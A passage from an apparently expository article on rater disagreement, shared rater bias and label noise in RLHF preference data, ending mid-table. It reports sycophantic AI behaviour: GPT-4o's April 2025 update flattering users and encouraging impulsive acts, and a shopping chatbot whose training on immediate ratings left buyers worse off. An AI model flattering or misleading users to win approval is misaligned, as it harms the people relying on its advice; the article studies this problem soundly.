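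Average opinion can differ from both orderings, because it depends on how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the rest gain 20. The average student gains 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels are against showing the information. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average student would lose 0.4, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ordering by average value from such comparisons alone.

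They also find that the Borda count and the average give the same ordering if rater differences are independent from answer to answer and have the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary normal noise. The earlier conversions from agreement to reliability used a normal model that assumes this. The assumption fits scattered differences in taste and accidental errors better than it fits a minority of raters with a large stake in one kind of answer.

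Whether the Borda count is a bad result depends partly on values. It gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than an average does. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A clearer drawback is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In practice, pairs also usually come from particular models rather than a uniform sample of all possible answers, so an answer's score may depend on what those models tended to produce.

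One approach is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They withheld each rater's criterion from the model. The answers explained 63% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but 41% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

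One experiment used prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its predicted scores, the figure was 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. However, the spread of predicted scores can't show whether raters disagreed because of lasting differences in taste or because of mistakes, since both are hidden from the model in the same way.

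### Adjusting scores for harsh and cautious raters

A rater's harshness cancels out in comparisons, but it can distort scores. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) tries to remove it with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for grading essays. The data are OpenAI's news summaries, which 15 raters scored from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 model set-ups, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

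The model predicts the odds that a rater gives one score instead of the score just below it:

log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

- θ_n is the quality of summary n.
- δ_i is how hard it is to score well on dimension i, such as coverage.
- ρ_j is the severity of rater j.
- τ_jk is rater j's threshold between scores k−1 and k.

Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. Given a choice between those two scores, a rater who is one unit more severe will choose the 6 only 27% of the time. A rater's thresholds capture centrality, the tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. If they are far apart, the rater gives a 7 only to superb summaries and a 1 only to terrible ones.

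Fitting the model requires different raters to judge some of the same summaries. If only one group of raters judges a set of summaries, low scores could mean harsh raters or poor summaries. In OpenAI's data, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept very close to the middle of the scale.

The adjustment changed the ranking. By average raw score, the best model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries. A smaller model with similar training came second, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, the third-place model and a 1.3-billion-parameter model also trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the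 models, partly because some models had harsher raters than others.

That explanation is uncertain. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A harsh rater who did so lowered every model's average, not just one. The larger human-feedback model also moved from third to second in a version of the analysis with no rater terms, so some of the change came from replacing raw scores with a statistical scale. The change of scale could matter a lot here because many raters gave mostly 7s.

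The bigger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries, because they could not estimate a joint one. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, and the paper doesn't describe how it aligned the 19 scales. If each fit set its own raters' average severity to zero, for instance, it could correct for differences among the raters of one source but not for one source having harsher raters than another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. The results are good evidence that raters use the rating scale differently, but weak evidence about which source produced the best summaries.

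Assigning raters carefully can prevent much of the problem. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated evaluations using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. It measured how often a repeated evaluation would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the original. For English to German, having the same rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with unrestricted assignment. Rescaling each rater's scores to a common mean and spread also helped, but most clearly when raters had been assigned poorly.

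### How much each extra rater adds

Averaging can reduce differences that neither design nor adjustment removes. Let T be the variance of the true scores and E the error variance of one rater. If the errors of k raters are independent, the variance of their average error is E/k, so the reliability of the average is

T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing T and E by their sum turns them into ρ, the reliability of a single rater, and 1 − ρ. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

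reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.40 and five raters, this is 2 / 2.6, or 0.77.

| Raters per response | Reliability | Correlation with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The second rater adds 0.17 to the reliability, while going from ten raters to twenty adds only 0.06. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes 14 raters. These figures assume that raters don't share errors.

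Pooling over many items can make a summary of people's preferences extremely reliable, even when each judgement is noisy. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people where in a chatbot's answer an advertisement should go. It repeatedly split 258 conversations into random halves and estimated the overall preference for four positions from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. These figures describe preferences averaged over many conversations, so they are little evidence of whether two people would agree about a single conversation.

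### More raters or more items

A budget of 1,000 judgements could cover 1,000 pairs once or 200 pairs five times. Suppose the aim is to estimate how far one model beats another on average. Let P be the variance of the true lead from prompt to prompt, E the variance that a single rater adds, N the number of prompts and K the number of raters per prompt. If every judgement comes from a different rater, the variance of the estimated lead is

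(P + E/K) / N = (K·P + E) / (N·K)

For a fixed number of judgements N·K, this is smallest when K is 1, because a second rater on the same prompt reduces only the rater noise, while a judgement on a new prompt reduces both kinds of variation. If P and E are in the ratio 4 to 6, as in the earlier example, using five raters per prompt requires 2.6 times as many judgements as using one for the same precision.

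Riley and colleagues also found, in their translation data, that one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. They caution that their raters were experts, and that tasks with noisier raters might favour a different split.

More raters per prompt are worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs as much as c judgements, the best number of raters per prompt is about √(c·E/P). With the same ratio of P to E, a prompt that costs as much as six judgements justifies three raters. Professional tasks that take an expert hours to write could easily cost that much.

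The number of raters also matters. If one rater likes a particular model's style, having that person judge more prompts won't average the preference out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between a near-perfect model and one with 30% of its responses scrambled. The simulation used real ratings of toxic comments, grouped in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When it ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were needed when it included them.

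Some evaluations need many raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran simulations based on toxicity and offensiveness ratings. When they measured the distance between a model's average response to each item and the human average, collecting up to 100 responses per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than adding items. This is because noise in either average makes even a perfect model appear to differ from humans, and since distances are never negative, the errors don't cancel across items. When they instead counted the items on which one model was closer than the other, it was better to have more items with fewer responses each. A developer therefore needs many raters per item to learn how opinion divides on each one, but not to learn only which model usually wins.

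The same choice arises when testing reward models. With a budget of 500 judgements, we could compare the two reward models from the earlier example, whose correlations with C are 0.85 and 0.54, on 500 pairs with one label each. Their accuracies of 68% and 61% then differ by about 2.7 standard errors. If we instead used 100 pairs, with the average of five raters as the label, the normal model predicts accuracies of 77% and 66%. This gap is wider, but it is only about 1.9 standard errors because there are so few pairs. Single labels are therefore better for choosing between these reward models, although repeated labels are better for finding out how close either one is to the raters' average opinion.

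Detecting small differences between models takes many judgements, however a developer divides them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the number required is inversely proportional to the average squared margin of preference, up to a constant factor. Detecting preferences of 55 to 45 therefore takes about four times as many judgements as detecting preferences of 60 to 40.

A reward model pools labels across similar answers during training, so repeated labels are less necessary. In a simple linear fit, labelling 1,000 pairs once reduces the noise as well as labelling 200 pairs five times each, and the 1,000 pairs cover more kinds of answer. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that, for a classifier trained with its algorithm, labelling many examples once is better when worker quality is above a threshold, though repeated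 labels can be better below it.

Evidence from emotion labelling also favours spreading labels across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of raters will label an item after seeing some of their votes. In one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.58 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.22. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed labelling budget evenly across items beat concentrating it on some of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

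With only one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether worker quality is above the threshold or how much of the disagreement comes from taste. The developer could collect one label for most pairs, give a random subset to several raters, and ask some of those raters to judge the same pairs again weeks later. Estimating the variance components would take far fewer pairs than training a reward model.

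## Whether raters' shared judgement tracks the values it stands for

Variance components measure how raters scatter around their average opinion, C, but not how far C is from V, the worth that developers want to train for. Suppose a hundred raters each label a thousand pairs. They might all pick the more accurate answer, or the one that sounds more accurate, which is often wrong. Either way, they could produce the same table of labels. Percentage agreement, kappa, alpha and the variance components depend only on that table, so no agreement statistic can detect an error that every rater makes. To find such an error, a developer has to compare the labels with something outside the table. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for annotation, keeps both correct labels and a bias shared by the judges as possible explanations of agreement as labels come in.

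### The limit on averaging

Let k raters judge an answer. Call the part of a rater's judgement that V does not predict the rater's error, with variance σ², and let the errors of any two raters correlate at c. The average error has a variance made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)cσ²] / k² = σ² × [(1 − c)/k + c]

Adding raters shrinks (1 − c)/k but does not change c. If c is 0.2, even infinitely many raters leave an error variance of 0.2σ², the same as five raters with independent errors. In general, k raters give the same error variance as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones.

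| Raters | Worth if c = 0.05 | Worth if c = 0.2 | Worth if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Endless | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for any set of information sources with related errors.

These limits are consistent with the Spearman-Brown formula, which gave ten raters a reliability of 0.87, because the formula treats C as the true score and C includes the shared error. In the earlier worked example, the reliability was 0.40 and the correlation between V and C was 0.80. If a single judgement has a variance of 1, C accounts for 0.40 of it, and 36% of that, or 0.14, is shared error. The rater's own error is 0.60, which brings the total error to 0.74 and makes c 0.14/0.74, or about 0.19. The average of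 ten such raters correlates with V at 0.75, and the average of a hundred at 0.79. If the same amount of error were independent across raters, the correlations would be 0.88 and 0.99.

Researchers can't calculate c from agreement data alone, because the calculation requires V. They can estimate it where trusted reference labels exist. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) does this for ten AI judges, whose errors correlated at 0.21 on average.

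### Known sources of shared error

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to features of the text, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the order of presentation. Length had the strongest association, with responses one standard deviation longer receiving 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 more for lists and headings and 2.14 fewer for refusals and disclaimers. These features predict single choices poorly. When people rated two samples from the same model, the feature weights predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time, equivalent to a correlation of 0.15 under the normal model. But pooling removes rater noise, so if single-rater reliability is 0.40, the same features would correlate with C at 0.24.

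Raters' preference for longer answers is probably partly justified, since it was stronger for longer prompts, which may need longer answers. Length is also hard to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people picked the better of two outputs 66.9% of the time, but the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers then reversed the difference in length and asked the same people to judge again. This still couldn't isolate a bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to hit a word count can change its quality.

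A confident tone misleads raters more clearly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. Cautious outputs were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

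Standard quality checks would not have caught this. In a related experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed well about factual errors, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, and over 97% of the time they rated an answer lower if it belonged to a different prompt. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression of an answer apparently affected their other judgements of it.

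Raters also reward agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. People also rated flattering advice about 9% higher in quality in the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

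Facts that are hard to check are another source of shared error. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four datasets in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful to their source or not. One unsupported sentence is supposed to make a summary unfaithful. But when five AI judges scored each sentence, the human labels often tracked the average score better than the lowest one. This held for all five judges on two of the datasets and for three judges on the other two. In one dataset, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed. A person checked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and found that 22 were real errors, which suggests that around three in ten of the passed summaries contained an error. The people who labelled these summaries had the source document, whereas raters who compare chatbot answers often have nothing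 to check them against.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's real preferences. In the paper's test, the adjustment led preference models to put more weight on factual accuracy. It requires information from outside the labels about where raters go wrong.

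Raters may also judge an action by what they think the model can do. For example, a short route along a cliff suits a skilled driver but not a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Each group had 46 people, who then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis used only choices that people were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that a random person from the crash group was more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two-thirds of the time, counting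 ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

A belief of this kind becomes a shared error when all raters get the same misleading briefing. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent with perfect control earned an average return of 7.92 when the labels were based on the assumption that it had perfect control, but 3.47 when they were based on the assumption that it acted at random half the time.

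Finally, raters can share a reading of the instructions that the developers didn't intend. If only some raters take "helpful" to mean "informative", their disagreement with the rest shows up in the statistics, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers may mistake it for a difference in values and personalise the model instead of fixing the instructions. If every rater shares the narrow reading, the statistics won't show the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether groups that judge most items alike still diverge on particular ones. Only the interviews could reveal a misreading that every rater shares.

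### An untested hypothesis about stressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that working conditions could also shift everyone's judgement. They suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels.

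Suppose, in their model, that strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall probability of choosing that answer then rises by 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the comforting answer an extra 0.12 in reward. Adding raters would not remove this shift, even if their states were independent, because it always favours the same kind of answer. If their states are correlated, the shift is also harder to measure. With groups of 200 raters and an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

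Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only the companies hold. The other four concern differences in how models respond, mostly to prompts about distress, and are weaker tests because a company that deliberately trained its model to be warm in a crisis could produce similar results. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

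### Comparing ratings with better-informed judgements

One way to look for shared error is to ask people for a rating, tell them how things turned out, and ask again. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 people and a shopping chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the study counted as regret.

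Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The other half used one trained on feedback from an evaluator that had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In both cases, the evaluator was an AI model instead of a human. The researchers also calculated each person's true utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

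| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for the two chatbots, although one left people much worse off. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they found a significant one for the other chatbot (p = 0.0005). If each person gave one immediate rating, these p-values imply correlations of about 0.07 (positive or negative) and 0.34, so ratings of the first chatbot may still have had a weak positive relationship with utility.

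The experiment measures validity in a setting where the problem is easy to see, because the chatbot knew something the user couldn't check and only one requirement mattered. Training had also already pushed the chatbot towards pleasing its evaluator, so the correlation could be higher for a model without that training.

Cheng and colleagues studied AI advice about personal conflicts in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people who got flattering replies saw themselves as more in the right than the others did, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the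 real ones. They were less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality than the others did.

Only the imagined conflicts have an outside standard, which is the community's verdict. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous real conflicts, so some users may have been right not to apologise. The experiments recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they later did. They show that ratings go up when flattery changes people's judgement of themselves. Calling the higher ratings an error assumes that good advice shouldn't change people's judgement in this way.

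In medicine, a safety rubric can serve as the outside standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares rubric scores with pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were longer and tended to have lower safety-critical scores, for both short and long case descriptions.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's replies flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

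The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes acted together, the episode doesn't show how much damage the ratings did alone.

Before release, offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who were given it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests relied on much the same judgement as the new reward signal, immediate approval, so they were likely to share its errors. There were fewer expert testers, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles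 for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and said it would add one. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### How higher agreement can lower validity

Developers who find that raters disagree may tighten the guidelines to make the ratings more reliable. But beyond a certain point, making a test more reliable can make it less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the explanation to Ledyard Tucker. If all the questions on a test were equally difficult and perfectly reliable, each person would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. The test would sort people into two groups without error, but it would not measure differences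 within each group.

The effect can be large. Suppose ability is normally distributed, and a test has 100 questions, each of which half of people can answer. If performance on each question has an underlying correlation of 0.5 with ability, the total score has a reliability of about 0.95 and a correlation with ability of 0.97. If the questions are perfectly reliable, the score's reliability rises to 1, but its correlation with ability falls to 0.80.

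Spearman's formula still holds, but it assumes fixed true scores, and here the change that raised reliability also changed the true scores. Guidelines for raters can also do both. Suppose an answer's worth depends equally on accuracy and tact, which are unrelated. Under open guidelines, raters consider both and share no errors, but their reliability is only 0.40. Stricter guidelines tell them to judge accuracy alone, and reliability rises to 0.90.

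| | Open guidelines | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 63% | 86% |
| One rater's correlation with V | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Average of two raters | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Average of endless raters | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The strict guidelines are slightly better if each answer gets one rating and the ratings aren't pooled, but the open guidelines are better with two or more raters. A reward model pools labels across many answers, so a developer who chooses guidelines by agreement alone could easily choose the worse set.

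It is unclear how often this happens. Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the paradox survives with a more suitable correlation coefficient, but over a smaller range, and that people had greatly exaggerated its importance for real tests. Stricter guidelines can also improve both reliability and validity. Requiring raters to check every sentence of a summary would probably improve both, because raters would check more thoroughly for what the label is supposed to mean. The risk is greatest when guidelines replace a hard judgement with one that is easy to agree on, as in the UCLA study of television violence. A developer can test for this by comparing labels made under the old and new guidelines with an outside standard.

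### The objection that values have no true score

All these comparisons assume that there is a V for raters to track. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) explain why classical test theory can't guarantee this. If intelligence is simply the true score on an IQ test, the test measures intelligence perfectly, but only in the trivial sense that every test measures its own true score. If intelligence is something else, the theory's model doesn't include it, and the tester has to assume that it exists and that the scores correlate with it.

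For preference data, C exists once raters give answers, but V may not. People may weigh honesty against kindness in ways that no single scale can represent, or form a view only when asked. A correlation of 0.80 between V and C would then be meaningless rather than unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues' examples of constructed preferences make this a practical worry for value-laden questions.

A developer could make C the target. Validity would then be perfect by definition, but the developer could no longer criticise the raters. OpenAI could not have said that users' approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o was misleading if approval was all it wanted. Ratings and choices also often conflict, so each way of asking would define a different target.

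Narrowing the target to a question with an observable answer is more useful. Whether a television has 8K resolution or a source supports a sentence doesn't depend on a theory of value. The correlation between raters' judgements and such a criterion estimates validity for one part of what developers want. But the estimate can be misleading if the criterion is only a consequence of what they care about. Borsboom and colleagues note that IQ tests can predict college grades, though no one designed them to measure grades.

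Several imperfect criteria can do more than one. Latent variable models treat different measures as indicators of a common quantity that nobody observes directly. Take immediate ratings, expert checks and later outcomes, and suppose their errors are unrelated. By the product rule, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their validities. Solving for the validity of the ratings gives

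validity of ratings = √(corr(ratings, checks) × corr(ratings, outcomes) / corr(checks, outcomes))

For example, if these correlations are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50, the estimated validity of the ratings is 0.60, even though no one has measured V. If experts and raters both favour long answers, the correlation between them will be too high, and so will the estimate. The measures should therefore have sources of error that are as different as possible. A latent variable model also defines bias in a way that developers can test. The ratings are biased by length if length predicts them among answers with the same value on the common quantity.

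When there is no good criterion, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes working out what a valid measure should do and checking many such predictions. For example, ratings of answer quality should fall when a factual error is inserted, stay the same when padding is added, and predict what people do with the advice. Ghafouri and colleagues list similar signs of a genuine preference, including stability over time and under rewording. A failed check can reveal a problem that agreement statistics would miss, although these checks don't produce a single coefficient.

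None of these replies removes the need to choose what the ratings should measure. Borsboom and colleagues conclude, to their own surprise, that validity inherently involves norms and values, because neither logic nor data determines what "measure" should mean. The same ratings can be highly valid if a company wants shoppers to leave the chat satisfied, but nearly worthless if it wants them to be satisfied with what they bought.

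## What a reward model learns from noisy labels

A reward model trained on many labels can average out raters' unrelated mistakes, but not the errors they share. This step in the chain can therefore reduce error as well as add it.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that answer A would beat answer B with probability p, and that an accident unrelated to either answer reverses a fraction ε of the labels. A's recorded win rate becomes

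p′ = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p

If p is above one half and fewer than half the labels are flipped, p′ is also above one half. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap for the pair, log(p′/(1 − p′)), therefore keeps its sign, though it is smaller than before.

| True gap | True win rate | Fitted gap, 20% flipped | Fitted gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
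| 3 | 95% | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Endless | 100% | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their true size. Large gaps shrink more, because even an answer that would always win with correct labels wins only a fraction 1 − ε of the time with noisy ones.

Random label flips also preserve the ranking of a whole set of answers. Under the conditions of Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate. Flipping each label with probability ε changes an average win rate W to ε + (1 − 2ε)·W, which leaves the order unchanged.

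Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage doesn't affect it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. Halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty β, although developers can undo this by rescaling the scores.

Random flips mainly increase the number of labels needed. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains policies on comparisons without a reward model, proves that independent flips with probability ε scale the expected update by 1 − 2ε without reducing the variance of each label. For close pairs, the same precision therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% flipped and 25 times as many with 40%.

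Rater noise can also depend on the answers, as when raters pay less attention to the difference between them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this by dividing every gap by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves all the gaps, so raters who used to get a pair right 90% of the time now get it right 75% of the time. This also keeps the answers in the same order.

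Simulations broadly agree with the arithmetic. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results followed the same trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found that rankings stayed nearly optimal when coin tosses replaced 30% of the judgements, which is equivalent to flipping 15% of them. But when the genuine judgements were already very noisy, the ranking missed its accuracy target.

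### Rater agreement is not the ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts one rater's choice. A model can score higher on this test than the rate at which two raters agree, though people often assume it can't. Two raters can disagree because either one made a mistake, but a perfect model of the consensus disagrees with a rater only when that rater is mistaken.

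For a given pair, let a be the share of raters who choose the more popular answer. A perfect model of the consensus always picks that answer, so it matches a random rater with probability a. Two random raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is never larger than a. Averaged over all pairs,

agreement = average of [1 + (2a − 1)²] / 2

ceiling = average of a

If raters agree at a rate g, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at predicting their labels lies between g and (1 + √(2g − 1))/2, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The upper bound follows because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

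| Two raters agree | Unanimous on some pairs, coin tosses on the rest | Normal model | Same split on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 72% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | 84% |

The agreement rate equals the ceiling only when raters are unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The normal model's 72% and 80%, derived earlier, are how often one rater picks the consensus answer.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a looser limit that holds for any number of possible labels. If raters' correct answers tend to coincide, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. With many raters, 63% agreement gives a limit of 79%. If the consensus counts as correct, a perfect model's accuracy against single labels equals the raters' average accuracy, so it has the same limit.

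Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in simulations that a model can beat rater agreement, especially when raters are noisy and apply different standards. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites one of their results, in which models reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 67% and humans 57%. It also warns against reading much into such a lead on a small test. If each label is 60% certain, a 100-item test will produce a score between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time.

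Anthropic's reward model picked the preferred answer in 67% to 74% of pairs, which is around the 72% ceiling estimated from agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. But the test labels came from crowdworkers alone, who may agree with each other more often, so the right ceiling may be higher. For a dataset like OpenAI's, where two raters agree about 73% of the time, a reward model that scores 73% would match the labels as often as another rater, but its score could still rise by about seven points.

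### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with a growing share of the labels flipped. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy.

That understates the damage, because random guessing already scores 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means scoring 66.5%, so the model's lead over guessing falls from 20 points to 16.5. Keeping 79% of the same peak, the share that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept on Anthropic's data, would mean scoring 55% and losing about three-quarters of the lead. Most results were much better than this one, but "unaffected" is too strong.

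The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the arithmetic requires. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI, the original models were overconfident, so flipping 30% of labels also cut the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu, whose experiment found that most human raters missed a swapped choice, also trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on corrupted labels. The training data were 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Wu measured accuracy on 8,552 unaltered test pairs, along with the margin, which is the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones.

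DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. In an ideal Bradley-Terry fit, every gap halves by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and large gaps halve sooner. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma's does not. Gemma trained for only one pass through the data, so its scores may have been far from the ideal fit even without added noise.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Share of lead over guessing lost |
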